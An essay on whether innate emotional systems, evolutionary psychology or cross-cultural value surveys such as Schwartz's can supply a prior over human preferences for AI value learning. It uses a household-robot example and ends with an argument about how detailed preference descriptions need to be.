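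Barrett and her co-authors theorise that the brain supplies only "core affect", a state that is more or less pleasant or unpleasant, and that people turn it into anger or sadness with concepts they have learned. They compare this with the way people who have words for colours see distinct bands in light that varies continuously.

If they are right, the innate part of the list shrinks to pleasant and unpleasant feelings. That would add almost nothing to a prior, because using a reward function already means assuming that a person finds some outcomes better than others. If Panksepp is right, the learner can at least start by assuming that losing a companion and meeting a predator are bad in different ways, and that company relieves the first kind of distress but not necessarily the second.

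### The dispute now

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux takes a third position. According to the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, he is among those who would reserve the word "emotion" for humans, and speaks instead of "survival circuits" that detect and respond to challenges. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), which applies Panksepp's framework to psychiatry, notes that LeDoux and his co-author Brown accept that these circuits drive behaviour but deny that they produce conscious feelings, which the two attribute to the cortex. The article concedes that nobody can demonstrate Panksepp's boldest claim, that animals subjectively experience these states, because researchers can measure only behaviour and brain activity.

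The disagreement between Panksepp and LeDoux matters to a value learner even though both predict the same behaviour. Suppose a loud bang makes a man drop his plate. If Panksepp is right, the circuit that made him flinch also made him feel bad, so quiet belongs in his reward function. If LeDoux is right, the circuit shows only that he will flinch, and whether he minds depends on how his cortex interprets the bang. The flinch could then be part of what Mindermann and Armstrong call the planner, along with his other reflexes and mistakes. A value learner that found the circuit still could not determine whether the flinch came from the man's reward function or his planner.

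Attempts to reconcile the two approaches have had mixed results. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reviewed a similar dispute between Barrett and Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. He concludes that each is right to reject the view they attack, and that they disagree less than they think. Panksepp had already argued that the two approaches could coexist, since learning gives the basic systems their final form. More recently, Van Heijst and colleagues proposed using basic emotion theory to explain bodily states and Barrett's theory to explain feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* that their theory covers more than feelings.

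Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the idea of a few basic emotions and classifies emotions by the specific reward or punishment involved, how it depends on what happens, and which actions are available. A list based on his theory would contain rewards and punishments rather than emotions. It would be longer than Panksepp's, but its items would be more like the features of a reward function.

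### A call for replication, and an objection

Sarma and Hay knew that their sources were in dispute and left the controversies for later papers. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) respond to the low replication rates found in psychology and biology. They propose replicating "linchpin" results, the ones on which many other conclusions depend, before anyone uses them to design AI systems. Their first candidates are the findings behind rival theories of emotion, and they cite Barrett's and LeDoux's work as evidence that the innate contribution to emotion is in doubt. They suggest choosing the studies through open debate or the Delphi protocol, a structured way to collect and combine expert opinions.

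Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, call replication the most immediate next step and announce an online project to collect candidate studies. Some of Panksepp's evidence, such as the drug results, is specific enough to repeat. But even a perfect replication wouldn't affect Barrett's argument, which is about what freezing means, since she doesn't deny that rats freeze. Sarma and his co-authors accept that replication suits only some of the relevant research, and want experts to work through the most important controversies in workshops and journal issues.

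The 2018 paper also divides human values in a second way. The first part is still the reward systems that all mammals share, perhaps with curiosity and skill acquisition added. The second covers reward systems with specifically human elaborations, such as family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving. The third covers the results of people's deliberation about their values, passed on through culture. Leaving the last portion of stew for a guest fits more easily into this division than into the original, where it would come under "culture" along with almost everything else.

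When readers discussed the first paper on an online forum, one of them found the use of mammalian values interesting but complained that "human cognition" and "human culture" looked like placeholders for complexity. The objection is strong, because in the formula for a source list the seven systems are only the sources, and cognition and culture are the whole process that turns them into a person's reward function. Sarma and Hay say almost nothing about how this process works. They hope that many apparent conflicts between people rest on compatible underlying values, as when two friends disagree about a restaurant, but a learner would still need to know how to find those values.

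The same reader questioned the seven-part division and preferred two basic drives, survival and reproduction, with SEEKING and PLAY as forms of learning that serve them. Two drives would be simpler to express mathematically, but this proposal confuses what evolution selected for with what people want. Couples who use contraception want sex without having children, and a learner that assumed a drive to reproduce would get their preferences wrong. Another reader replied that evolution is more likely to have produced many modules of limited scope than a single module for survival. That reply supports a list of specific systems like Panksepp's, but not his particular seven.

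### Dearnaley's definition

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) defines human values without a fixed list, as the evolved adaptations that humans, as social animals, have about which outcomes they prefer. Its examples of what people value include flowers, parks, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, truth, beauty, honesty and freedom within limits. Some adaptations serve the individual, who might want all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money is not theirs.

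Dearnaley offers this definition as a clearer target than coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. An AI system that already had the goal of learning human values would take the definition as its research question and turn to evolutionary psychology for the answer. Dearnaley's examples illustrate the definition but are not a complete list.

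He thinks evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which leaves some pairs unranked, so he does not expect the result to be a utility function. A utility function u is compatible with a partial ordering if u(x) > u(y) whenever the ordering puts x above y, and many functions can meet this condition.

Suppose people's evolved intuitions establish only that human extinction is the worst of ten possible futures. Ten futures can be ranked without ties in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and putting extinction last leaves 9! = 362,880. If the intuitions also establish that one particular fair future is better than one particular unfair one, half of these remain. Together, the two judgments eliminate 95% of the rankings but leave 181,440, each compatible with infinitely many utility functions because the gaps between the futures can be any size.

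A prior based on this ordering would give very little probability to the incompatible functions and rely on evidence about the person to choose among the rest. This would protect against disasters, such as the household robot poisoning the family, but it would not help the robot choose between a new sauce and another meat. Dearnaley accepts that societies can balance individual rights and group cohesion differently and still be compatible with evolved intuitions.

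In the discussion under *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley adds that some adaptations may be conditional. For example, if people who grew up in a society under threat consistently gave more weight to social cohesion, that tendency might be an adaptation. The definition would then include the rule "if your society was in danger during your formative years, weight cohesion more highly". This rule would supply a small part of the missing account of how a life history turns shared sources into an adult's weights. Dearnaley presents it as a hypothetical and offers no evidence for it.

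Dearnaley says that evolutionary psychology does not yet describe human values accurately enough to align an AI system, and that much of it "might be characterized as" plausible just-so hypotheses, which are easier to invent than to test. He says value learners would have to more or less solve evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology and psychology as well. They would also need to decide what to do about adaptations that now harm people, such as the taste for sugar and fat. Evolutionary theory doesn't settle this, so Dearnaley suggests asking what people would want on reflection, which is close to Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. One commenter concludes that Dearnaley's proposal continues Yudkowsky's rather than replacing it.

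Another commenter argues that "shared genetics can lead to different blood and tissue types", and so to different ethical types. Dearnaley answers that his definition covers the moral intuitions that the great majority of people share and does not settle questions on which they disagree. He has not specified what to do if, say, 2–4% of people have different values because they carry different gene variants. The commenter thinks the split in politics is closer to 50–50.

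The analogy with blood types shows that a trait can evolve without being universal, since natural selection can maintain several variants in one population. It does not show that ethical types exist, because an even political split could equally come from upbringing, or from people with similar values who disagree about the facts. But if the definition includes only what nearly everyone shares, as in Dearnaley's reply, then agreement determines what counts as a human value, and the evolutionary part of the definition no longer does.

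The same commenter objects that values derived from evolution would favour one's own tribe. Dearnaley agrees that they did on the savannah, but says that in a world with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should define their tribe as the whole species. That may be good advice, but it comes from reasoning about modern conditions, so a learner that looked only for evolved preferences could learn tribal loyalty without the argument for extending it.

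### What a genome could fix

Evolutionary psychologists often claim that evolution gave the mind quite specific contents. *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints* (Sznycer, 2017) describes separate systems for detecting cheats, reasoning about precautions, inferring other people's mental states and learning which animals are dangerous. On this view, the mind even has a concept that distinguishes free riders from people who try to contribute and fail. If these contents are innate, a designer could write a far more detailed list than Panksepp's and still expect it to hold for everyone.

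Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome cannot directly specify preferences over learned concepts. People form concepts such as death or family through experience, and the brain cells that come to represent them differ from person to person. The genome is fixed before this learning happens, so to attach a preference to "family", it would have to encode in advance where that concept will form in the brain. AI researchers struggle to find a given concept in a trained neural network even when they can inspect every number in it, and the genome contains no information about what a particular brain has learned. It can, however, encode a sensor and its connection to a reward, as it does for sugar on the tongue.

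Byrnes similarly distinguishes innate drives from learned values. In his account, genes build the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce rewards and other signals according to fairly simple innate rules. The cortex learns a model of the world from scratch, and people come to want the things in that model that those signals have favoured. For instance, an innate rule makes a salty taste more rewarding when the body is short of salt. A man's fondness for his grandmother's stew is a learned value, because no innate rule could refer to his grandmother or her stew.

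Panksepp's description of the seven systems as "largely objectless" at first fits this division well. A rat's fear system initially responds to pain, sudden sounds and the smell of cats, but the rat fears the sight of a cat only after one has threatened it. Genes can build receptors for the smell, but the rat has to learn what a cat looks like and what that sight means.

Dearnaley claims in the discussion of his post that people seem to have built-in recognition of snakes and spiders and quickly learn from others which species to fear, though they are not born afraid of either. Such a detector would only have to respond to a certain shape and speed up learning when the shape appears. It would not have to find the learned concept "viper". Turner's argument therefore leaves room for genes to influence preferences over learned concepts indirectly, as long as a crude cue is available. The distinctive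 shape of snakes is such a cue, but it is hard to think of one that would pick out a free rider.

Dearnaley also says that one description of human values fits in a genome of about 4 GB. Three billion letters at two bits each come to only about 0.75 GB, but at either size the genome describes how to grow a brain, and an adult's values depend on what that brain then learns. Shard theory holds that values grow out of reinforcement during a person's life. One of its proponents, in *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, rejects the idea that genes determine values in a complicated way. The same writer expects to find most evolutionary psychology implausible but admits to having read little of it, so that expectation carries less weight than the argument. Within psychology, Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) go at least as far. In *How Deep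 Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, they argue that evolutionary psychology's core assumptions are incompatible with taking psychological development seriously.

A preference found everywhere could still be learned rather than innate. Almost every child meets some people who shirk and others who try and fail, so a learned concept of the free rider could be as widespread as an innate one. For most purposes a designer does not need to know whether a preference is innate, because a prior needs preferences that people share, whether through genes or common experience. The difference matters when the experience changes. If household robots did all the work, children might rarely see anyone shirk, and a preference that earlier generations had all learned could disappear while an innate one remained.

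## Lists drawn from cross-cultural surveys

If a prior only needs preferences that people share, psychologists can look for them by asking people in many countries what matters to them, without studying brains or genes. The main list of this kind comes from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values.

### How Schwartz built his list

A value inventory is a list of values that psychologists build and test, usually with a questionnaire. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His list therefore includes values such as security and independence but omits hunger and thirst, which Panksepp classed as bodily feelings, and specific tastes, such as a preference for blue ties or a particular sauce.

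Earlier researchers had mostly collected value words and then narrowed them down. Milton Rokeach, for example, took words from the literature, interviews in Michigan and personality traits, and reduced them to 36 values. Schwartz instead derived ten values from three things that every society has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival of the group. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people can only live together if they restrain impulses that would hurt others. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided some of the ten values further.

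| Value | Central goal | Subdivisions since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal, societal |
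| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Rules, interpersonal |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of a culture or religion | None |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, tolerance, nature |

With two additions, face (protecting one's public image) and humility, the refined list has 19 values.

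The theory also arranges the values in a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. It predicts that a person can usually pursue neighbouring values in the same action, while values on opposite sides conflict. For instance, someone who accepts inherited customs will find it harder to seek novelty, and someone set on personal success may neglect people who need help. Schwartz groups the values into openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), which opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power), which opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

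A learning method could use the circle to predict which weights rise and fall together. Suppose the household robot discovers that the man values tradition highly. It can raise its estimates for conformity and security and lower its estimate for stimulation before he has made any choice that involves them. It would then replace the pork with a familiar lamb stew rather than a dish he has never tried.

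### The two questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 or 57 values, such as "equality" or "devout", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 ("of supreme importance") through 0 ("not important") to −1, for a value they oppose. Local researchers translate the survey, and a second translator translates it back into English so that Schwartz can check it.

Rating abstract values worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people instead read short descriptions of a person's goals and rate how similar that person is to them. One describes a man who thinks it is important to listen to people who are different from him. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tried the questionnaire with 3,210 South Africans, 5,867 Italians and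 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 to 14, and found that the values were related in ways similar to those in the theory. The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values.

To test the theory, Schwartz calculates how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlate within a sample. A program then places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. If the theory is right, "helpful", "honest" and the other benevolence items should fall in one region, with universalism on one side and conformity and tradition on the other. He accepts a region as representing a value if he had assigned at least 70% of the items in it to that value beforehand.

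Researchers draw the boundaries after they see the map, which leaves some room for judgment. But the method can also rule out a value. Schwartz included items for an eleventh value, spirituality, but left it off the list because he found a distinct region for it in only 42% of samples, even after relaxing the criterion.

Calling the remaining values universal could mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence: people everywhere recognise them, the values relate to one another in the same way everywhere, people rank them alike, or people act on them alike.

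### Whether people everywhere recognise the values

The first large test, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), covered 20 countries and concluded that the ten values, and most of the individual items that represent them, had reasonably equivalent meanings across most groups. When Schwartz averaged the results of 36 samples from the study, all ten values appeared as separate regions in the predicted places. However, averaging removes the differences between cultures, and he had changed the theory to fit where the value of tradition appeared.

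By 1993 Schwartz had surveyed 97 samples from 44 countries, a total of 25,863 people, mostly schoolteachers and university students. All ten of his values formed separate regions in 29% of the samples. In another 39%, eight were separate and two had merged. If values that merge with a neighbour on the circle count as present, all ten appeared in 84% of samples and at least eight in 98%. So people across these countries seem to recognise these broad areas of concern, though many do not separate benevolence sharply from conformity.

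Schwartz also invited local researchers to add values he might have missed. In the 19 samples with added items, almost all the additions fell into an existing region (chastity into tradition, for example). The exception was a group of four good-citizenship items among Polish teachers, but the same items fell within security among Polish students. This is fairly good evidence that the list is complete for guiding principles. It can't show that the list is complete for everything people want, because researchers who know the survey is about guiding principles will not add everyday wants such as salt.

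*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports the largest test of the 19-value list, with answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. For 15 of the 19 values, the three portraits used to measure each value drew consistent answers in at least 41 of the 49 groups, but those for humility did so in only four. People treated the six self-transcendence values as distinct in virtually every group. They treated achievement and the two forms of power as distinct in only about half the groups, and this distinction was weaker in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce, people have less reason to distinguish one kind of self-interest from another.

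Shorter questionnaires distinguish fewer values. The European Social Survey uses 21 portraits. *Bringing Values Back In* assessed them in representative samples from 20 countries and found that they can separate only seven of the ten values. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* warns that scores from the portrait questionnaire may combine different goals under one name, and proposes 15 narrower values instead. The number of values on the list therefore depends partly on how many questions people will answer. Schwartz and Cieciuch accept this because they see the circle of values as continuous, and researchers have divided it into as few as two values and as many as 19.

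### Whether a question measures the same thing in each language

Comparisons between countries also depend on measurement invariance, whether a question measures the same thing in each language. Researchers test it at three levels. Configural invariance means the same questions measure the same values in every group. Metric invariance means a given increase in how much people care about a value raises their answers by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance means people in different groups who care equally about a value give the same answer on average.

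If the Polish phrase for "religious customs" sounds warmer than the Finnish one, a Pole and a Finn who care equally about tradition might answer 5 and 4. Scalar invariance then fails, but metric invariance can still hold, because caring more about tradition would raise the score by the same amount in both languages.

Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for openness, conservation and self-transcendence. Self-enhancement came close after they adjusted the model. Scalar invariance failed by a wide margin for all four. For self-transcendence, an index of model fit fell from 0.947 to 0.877, when the permitted fall was 0.01. They had expected this because few studies with so many groups achieve scalar invariance. Still, the failure means that a designer cannot simply use a country's average score for tradition as the starting weight for people who live there.

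### Whether the values relate in the same way

Of the two main oppositions between values, openness against conservation appeared in 96 of Schwartz's 97 samples, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence appeared in 94. The exact order of values around the circle was less regular. Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn each sample's order into the predicted one. Ten samples needed no swaps, and the median was 1.7, well below the seven or more that would be consistent with a random order.

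Schwartz and Cieciuch compared the map for each of their 49 groups with a map for all groups combined. Every group matched the combined map on one of the two dimensions. On the other, 40 groups matched, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

Survey data can match the circular map of values even if neighbouring values correlate negatively, as long as other pairs correlate more negatively, because the map shows only which values lie closer together. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) examined the correlations themselves, using ten surveys with about 467,000 respondents in 104 countries. People who valued openness to change also tended to value self-enhancement, and people who valued conservation also tended to value self-transcendence. But openness and self-transcendence, neighbours on the circle, correlated negatively.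 In most countries the main division was between values that concern oneself and values that concern other people.

Rudnev and colleagues subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores to correct for people who rate everything highly. The adjusted scores add up to roughly zero, so some of the correlations between them have to be negative. This adjustment can't explain why correlations between neighbouring values were weaker in richer countries, a pattern that held across several surveys and after controlling for education and inequality. Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 European samples from 33 countries, and Rudnev and colleagues report that this study found only the division between self and others in the Eastern European samples.

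Individuals also differ in how their values relate to each other. Rudnev and colleagues describe an earlier study that sorted Europeans into five groups by their values. Four groups, with about 80% of the people, lay along a line from concern for self to concern for others. The remaining 20% valued both openness and the welfare of others, and in some less developed countries no respondents belonged to this group. A robot designed to predict that adventurous people care less about others would therefore make more mistakes in a rich country than in a poor one. Its designers could use the circle of values to decide which weights should be correlated, but they would have to estimate the strength of the correlations from local data.

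### Whether people rank the values alike

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares average value rankings in 63 nations. The data come from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 teachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54.

| Value | Representative samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
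| Self-direction | 2 (tied) | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2 (tied) | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For each sample, they correlated its average ratings with the average of the other samples in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The result does not seem to depend on the choice of items either. When they randomly split the items for each value into two halves, the two rankings correlated at 0.84 on average.

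The main exception was Africa, where the mean correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In every black African sample, conformity ranked first and self-direction ranked unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. Answers in several of these samples were less reliable, which may explain part of the gap. But the African samples agreed closely with one another (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students), which unreliable answers alone would not produce. A robot that started from the worldwide average would therefore systematically rank conformity too low and self-direction too high for the typical Ugandan teacher.

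A high correlation can also hide real differences. Power scores so low almost everywhere that two groups can disagree about the middle of the list and still correlate strongly. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Translation may also affect the middle of the ranking. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that metric invariance is enough to compare rankings between cultures, but a phrase that makes tradition sound more attractive in one language will move it up that group's ranking. Such a phrase could reverse the order of achievement and security, which are close together, but not that of benevolence and power, which are far apart.

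Tradition, the value most relevant to the man who refuses pork, varies most from group to group. On a six-point scale, the middle half of the group averages in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data spans 0.61 points for tradition and 0.15 for personal security. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that most of the samples were not representative and that the averages are not strictly comparable, so these figures are a rough guide.

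### Differences within countries

All these rankings are averages, which may not match the preferences of the individuals a robot lives with. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much values vary across countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three data sets: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity appeared to be both shared within countries and different between them.

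In later work on 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language explained between 7% and 17% of the variance in people's values, which leaves at least 83% within the groups. For comparison, it explained between 3% and 12% of the variance in personality.

Knowing a person's language adds little information to a prior over their values. Suppose the weight people put on tradition has a standard deviation of 1 worldwide. If language explains 17% of the variance, knowing a person's language reduces the standard deviation to √0.83, or 0.91. If it explains 7%, the standard deviation only falls to 0.96. Schwartz and Cieciuch measure each value with three portraits, and the scores have an average reliability of 0.70, so about 70% of their variance reflects real differences between people. Asking the person about all three portraits would therefore reduce the standard deviation to about √0.30, or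 0.55.

The calculation depends on the optimistic assumption that answers about portraits measure what will guide his choices. It also treats the language figure as an average, although a particular religious rule may follow cultural lines much more closely than "tradition" in general does. Still, a small difference between countries does not mean that everyone agrees, because people within each country can have very different values even when the national averages are identical.

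### Whether the values predict behaviour alike

A value learner mostly needs information about how people's values affect what they do. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from 19 countries or territories that link the survey's values to voting, religious observance, consumer purchases, cooperation, delinquency and the choice of a university subject or medical specialty. The links were in the directions the researchers had predicted. Schwartz and Bardi also report that, in Finland and Israel, people who wanted to make a good impression were no more likely than others to rate values as important.

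This evidence shows that people's ratings are related to what they do. But although religious values go with religious observance in several countries, the link may not be equally strong in each. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same behaviour in many countries and compare the results. Metric invariance makes such a comparison legitimate, but doesn't guarantee that the links will be equal. None of the 19 places is in Africa, where the rankings differ most. Many of the behaviours are also decisions that people think over, such as choosing a career. It is much less certain that the ratings would predict choices people make with less thought, such as whether to take the last portion of stew.

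The ratings in Schwartz's survey are not weights in a reward function. A man may rate tradition 6 and personal security 5, but this doesn't show how much safety he would give up to keep a custom. Schwartz chose ratings over rankings partly because people may find some values, such as health and social order, impossible to compare directly, but a method that adds up weighted features has to compare them.

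### Lists of desires, needs and moral rules

*Multifaceted Nature of Intrinsic Motivation* (2004), by the psychologist Steven Reiss, describes 16 basic desires: power, curiosity, independence, status, social contact, vengeance, honour, idealism, physical exercise, romance, family, order, eating, acceptance, tranquillity and saving. Reiss found them by asking people how far they agreed with statements about their goals and using factor analysis to group statements that drew similar answers. He holds that everyone has all 16 desires but in different strengths, so his theory provides a list without fixed weights. Factor analysis can show that the people surveyed distinguish vengeance from status, but showing that everyone does requires samples from many cultures.

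In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener used Gallup surveys from 123 countries to examine six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every region of the world, people who had met more of these needs reported higher well-being. Food and shelter mattered most for how people evaluated their lives, while social support and respect mattered most for how often they felt good. They also found that a need could contribute to well-being even when more basic needs were unmet.

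This is a different sense of "universal" from Schwartz's. A man may benefit from friends without regarding friendship as a guiding principle, or even wanting company. Such evidence may be more useful than his stated values to a robot that aims to improve his life, but it is less useful for predicting his choices, because people do not always choose what makes them happier. The results are also correlations, so some people may have more friends because they are happy.

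In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. In 961 of the 962 passages that contained such a judgment, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

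The ethnographic records are valuable because they cover small-scale societies that questionnaires miss; Schwartz's tests, for example, are limited to literate cultures. But ethnographers did not ask about all seven behaviours everywhere, so if a society's record doesn't mention bravery, its people may be indifferent to it or may never have discussed it with a visitor. The judgments also concern each behaviour separately. People in two societies may approve of both helping kin and dividing resources fairly, yet disagree about a father who gives his son the largest portion.

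| List | Items | What each item is | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 10 or 19 | A guiding principle | Whether ratings form the same pattern across cultures |
| Reiss | 16 | A desire that differs in strength | Whether statements about goals form separate groups |
| Tay and Diener | 6 | A condition for living well | Whether meeting the need goes with well-being |
| Curry and colleagues | 7 | A form of cooperation | Whether people judge it morally good |

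The lists differ in content as well as length. Reiss's list includes eating, and Tay and Diener's includes food. Schwartz excludes bodily needs by definition, and Curry and colleagues consider only cooperation. Vengeance appears only on Reiss's list. Tay and Diener include autonomy, and Curry and colleagues include deference to superiors. Schwartz includes both, as self-direction and conformity, and places them nearly opposite each other in his circle of values.

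Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a need and a moral rule can both be real. But a designer cannot simply merge the lists, because they overlap. A learner that treated Reiss's "family", Tay and Diener's "social support", Schwartz's "benevolence" and Curry's "helping kin" as four separate features would count much of the same evidence four times. A designer who chose one list would have to defend the choice. Schwartz's list would let the robot represent the man's religious rule, under "tradition", but not his hunger, while Tay and Diener's would let it represent his hunger but not the rule.

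### Stability over a lifetime

Schwartz and Cieciuch define a person's values as forming a "relatively enduring" order of importance, so the the claim that this order lasts needs separate evidence. Taufik Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley, in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), followed New Zealand adults for three years and found high rank-order stability. People who cared more about tradition than other participants did at the start usually still did at the end.

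Three years is a small part of a life, and people's rank order can stay stable even if they all change together. For example, all adults might come to value security more as they age. Schwartz and Bardi's comparison of teachers and students is consistent with such a shift. The teachers, who were older, gave more importance to security, tradition and conformity, and less to hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi attribute this to the teachers being more settled in their institutions and obligations. However, the two groups also differ in occupation and year of birth, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of a teaching career or of growing up in a different decade.

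A robot could therefore reasonably treat a man's broad priorities as constant over a few years of dinners, but it should allow for gradual change over several decades.

### Which kind of prior the surveys could support

The surveys do not support a weighted list of values. Most of the variation in values is between people in the same country, the African rankings differ from the worldwide average, and importance ratings do not measure how much of one value people would give up for another.

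Cross-cultural surveys offer little support for a list of the sources of human preferences. Schwartz's theory names biological and social requirements as the sources of its ten values, but his surveys test the values and not their derivation. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because children learn it early in the family, where cooperation is most necessary. They call this explanation plausible but say there is no definitive empirical answer. A value learner could not use it to predict which values a particular upbringing would produce.

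An unweighted list fits the evidence best. A designer could list the ten values and use the worldwide ranking as a first guess at their weights, with a wide spread around each. The circle would add positive correlations between some weights, with strengths that depend on the country. Where the evidence is weaker, as with humility or the two forms of power, the designer could use the broader value.

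It is less clear whether the list could also fix the signs of the weights. Schwartz's scale includes −1 because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another find desirable, so a prior based on it should assign some probability to a person opposing tradition. Curry and colleagues' results are better evidence for fixed signs, but only for seven forms of cooperation and only when nothing else is at stake.

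Such a prior would still not give the robot a reward function for dinner. After three questions, the robot might infer with fair confidence that tradition matters to the man, but it would not have learned whether his tradition forbids pork or requires him to serve it at weddings.

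## The level of detail at which preferences are described

The grain size of a preference description is its level of detail. "He cares about tradition" and "he won't eat pork" may both be true of the same man, but a robot can plan a meal for him only with the second, more detailed description.

Sarma and Hay borrow an example from negotiation theory. Two friends choosing a restaurant disagree because one wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. But if the first likes spicy food and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Sarma and Hay suggest that a very capable AI system might find similar compromises that people miss when cultures disagree.

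### What grain size measures

To extend the example, suppose the friends live in a town with eight restaurants: two Indian, two Thai, two Italian, a steakhouse and a sushi bar. Only the Indian and Thai restaurants serve spicy food, and only the Thai and Italian ones serve noodles. Any description of a preference divides these options into those that satisfy it and those that don't. One description is finer than another if every option that satisfies it also satisfies the other, but not vice versa. "Indian" is finer than "spicy", because both Indian restaurants serve spicy food but so do the Thai ones. "Spicy" and "noodles" overlap, but neither is finer than the other.

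The number of bits a description provides measures how much it narrows the choice. If n of N options satisfy the description, it provides log₂(N/n) bits, so each bit halves the number of options left. The last column of the table gives invented figures for the share of the town's diners who would choose one of the remaining restaurants.

| Description | Restaurants left | Bits | Diners who choose one of them |
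|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Spicy | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| Indian | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| The lamb biryani that one Indian restaurant serves | 1 | 3 | 20% |

The share cannot rise as the description gets finer, because everyone who goes out for the biryani also goes to an Indian restaurant. Coarse preferences are also easier to reconcile. "Spicy" and "noodles" each leave four restaurants, and the two Thai ones are on both lists. "Indian" and "Italian" leave two each, with none in common.

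But nobody can tell from "Indian" alone that the friend wants spicy food. He might have chosen Indian food because it is cheap, because he is a vegetarian or because he grew up with it. Every specific preference falls under many more general ones, and the Thai compromise works only if the robot picks the one that explains his choice.

The number of bits a description provides depends on the options as well as the description. "Indian" provides no bits in a town where every restaurant is Indian. Specific wording also doesn't make a description fine-grained. "Anywhere but the sushi bar" rules out one restaurant and leaves seven, so it provides only 0.19 bits.

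A preference's level of detail is separate from its strength. A man who hasn't eaten for two days badly wants food and doesn't care where it comes from, while a regular at a restaurant may only slightly prefer one biryani to another. In the weighted sum of features, the weight w represents strength, and the level of detail depends on how the designer defines the feature f.

The level of detail is also separate from certainty, the probability the learner assigns to a preference. A robot that has just met the man should be more confident that he will choose spicy food than that he will choose the biryani. But if he has ordered the biryani every Friday for ten years, the robot can be nearly certain of a very specific preference.

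Sarma and Hay's example mixes level of detail with the distinction between instrumental preferences (for things people want as a means to something else) and final ones (for things they want for their own sake). The friend wants Indian food as a means to spicy food, so his more detailed preference is the instrumental one. But a preference for more money is usually instrumental too, even though it is so broad that many outcomes would satisfy it. A detailed preference can also be final, as when a man wants his grandmother's stew for its own sake and no other salty stew will do.

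### The argument against a single universal list

Grain size creates a difficulty for any fixed list of preferences, which we can set out as an argument:

1. A prior helps a value learner only if its items predict what people choose.
2. Items that are coarse enough for everyone to share predict few choices.
3. Items that are fine enough to predict many choices are not ones that everyone shares.
4. So no single list of items can be both universal and useful as a prior.
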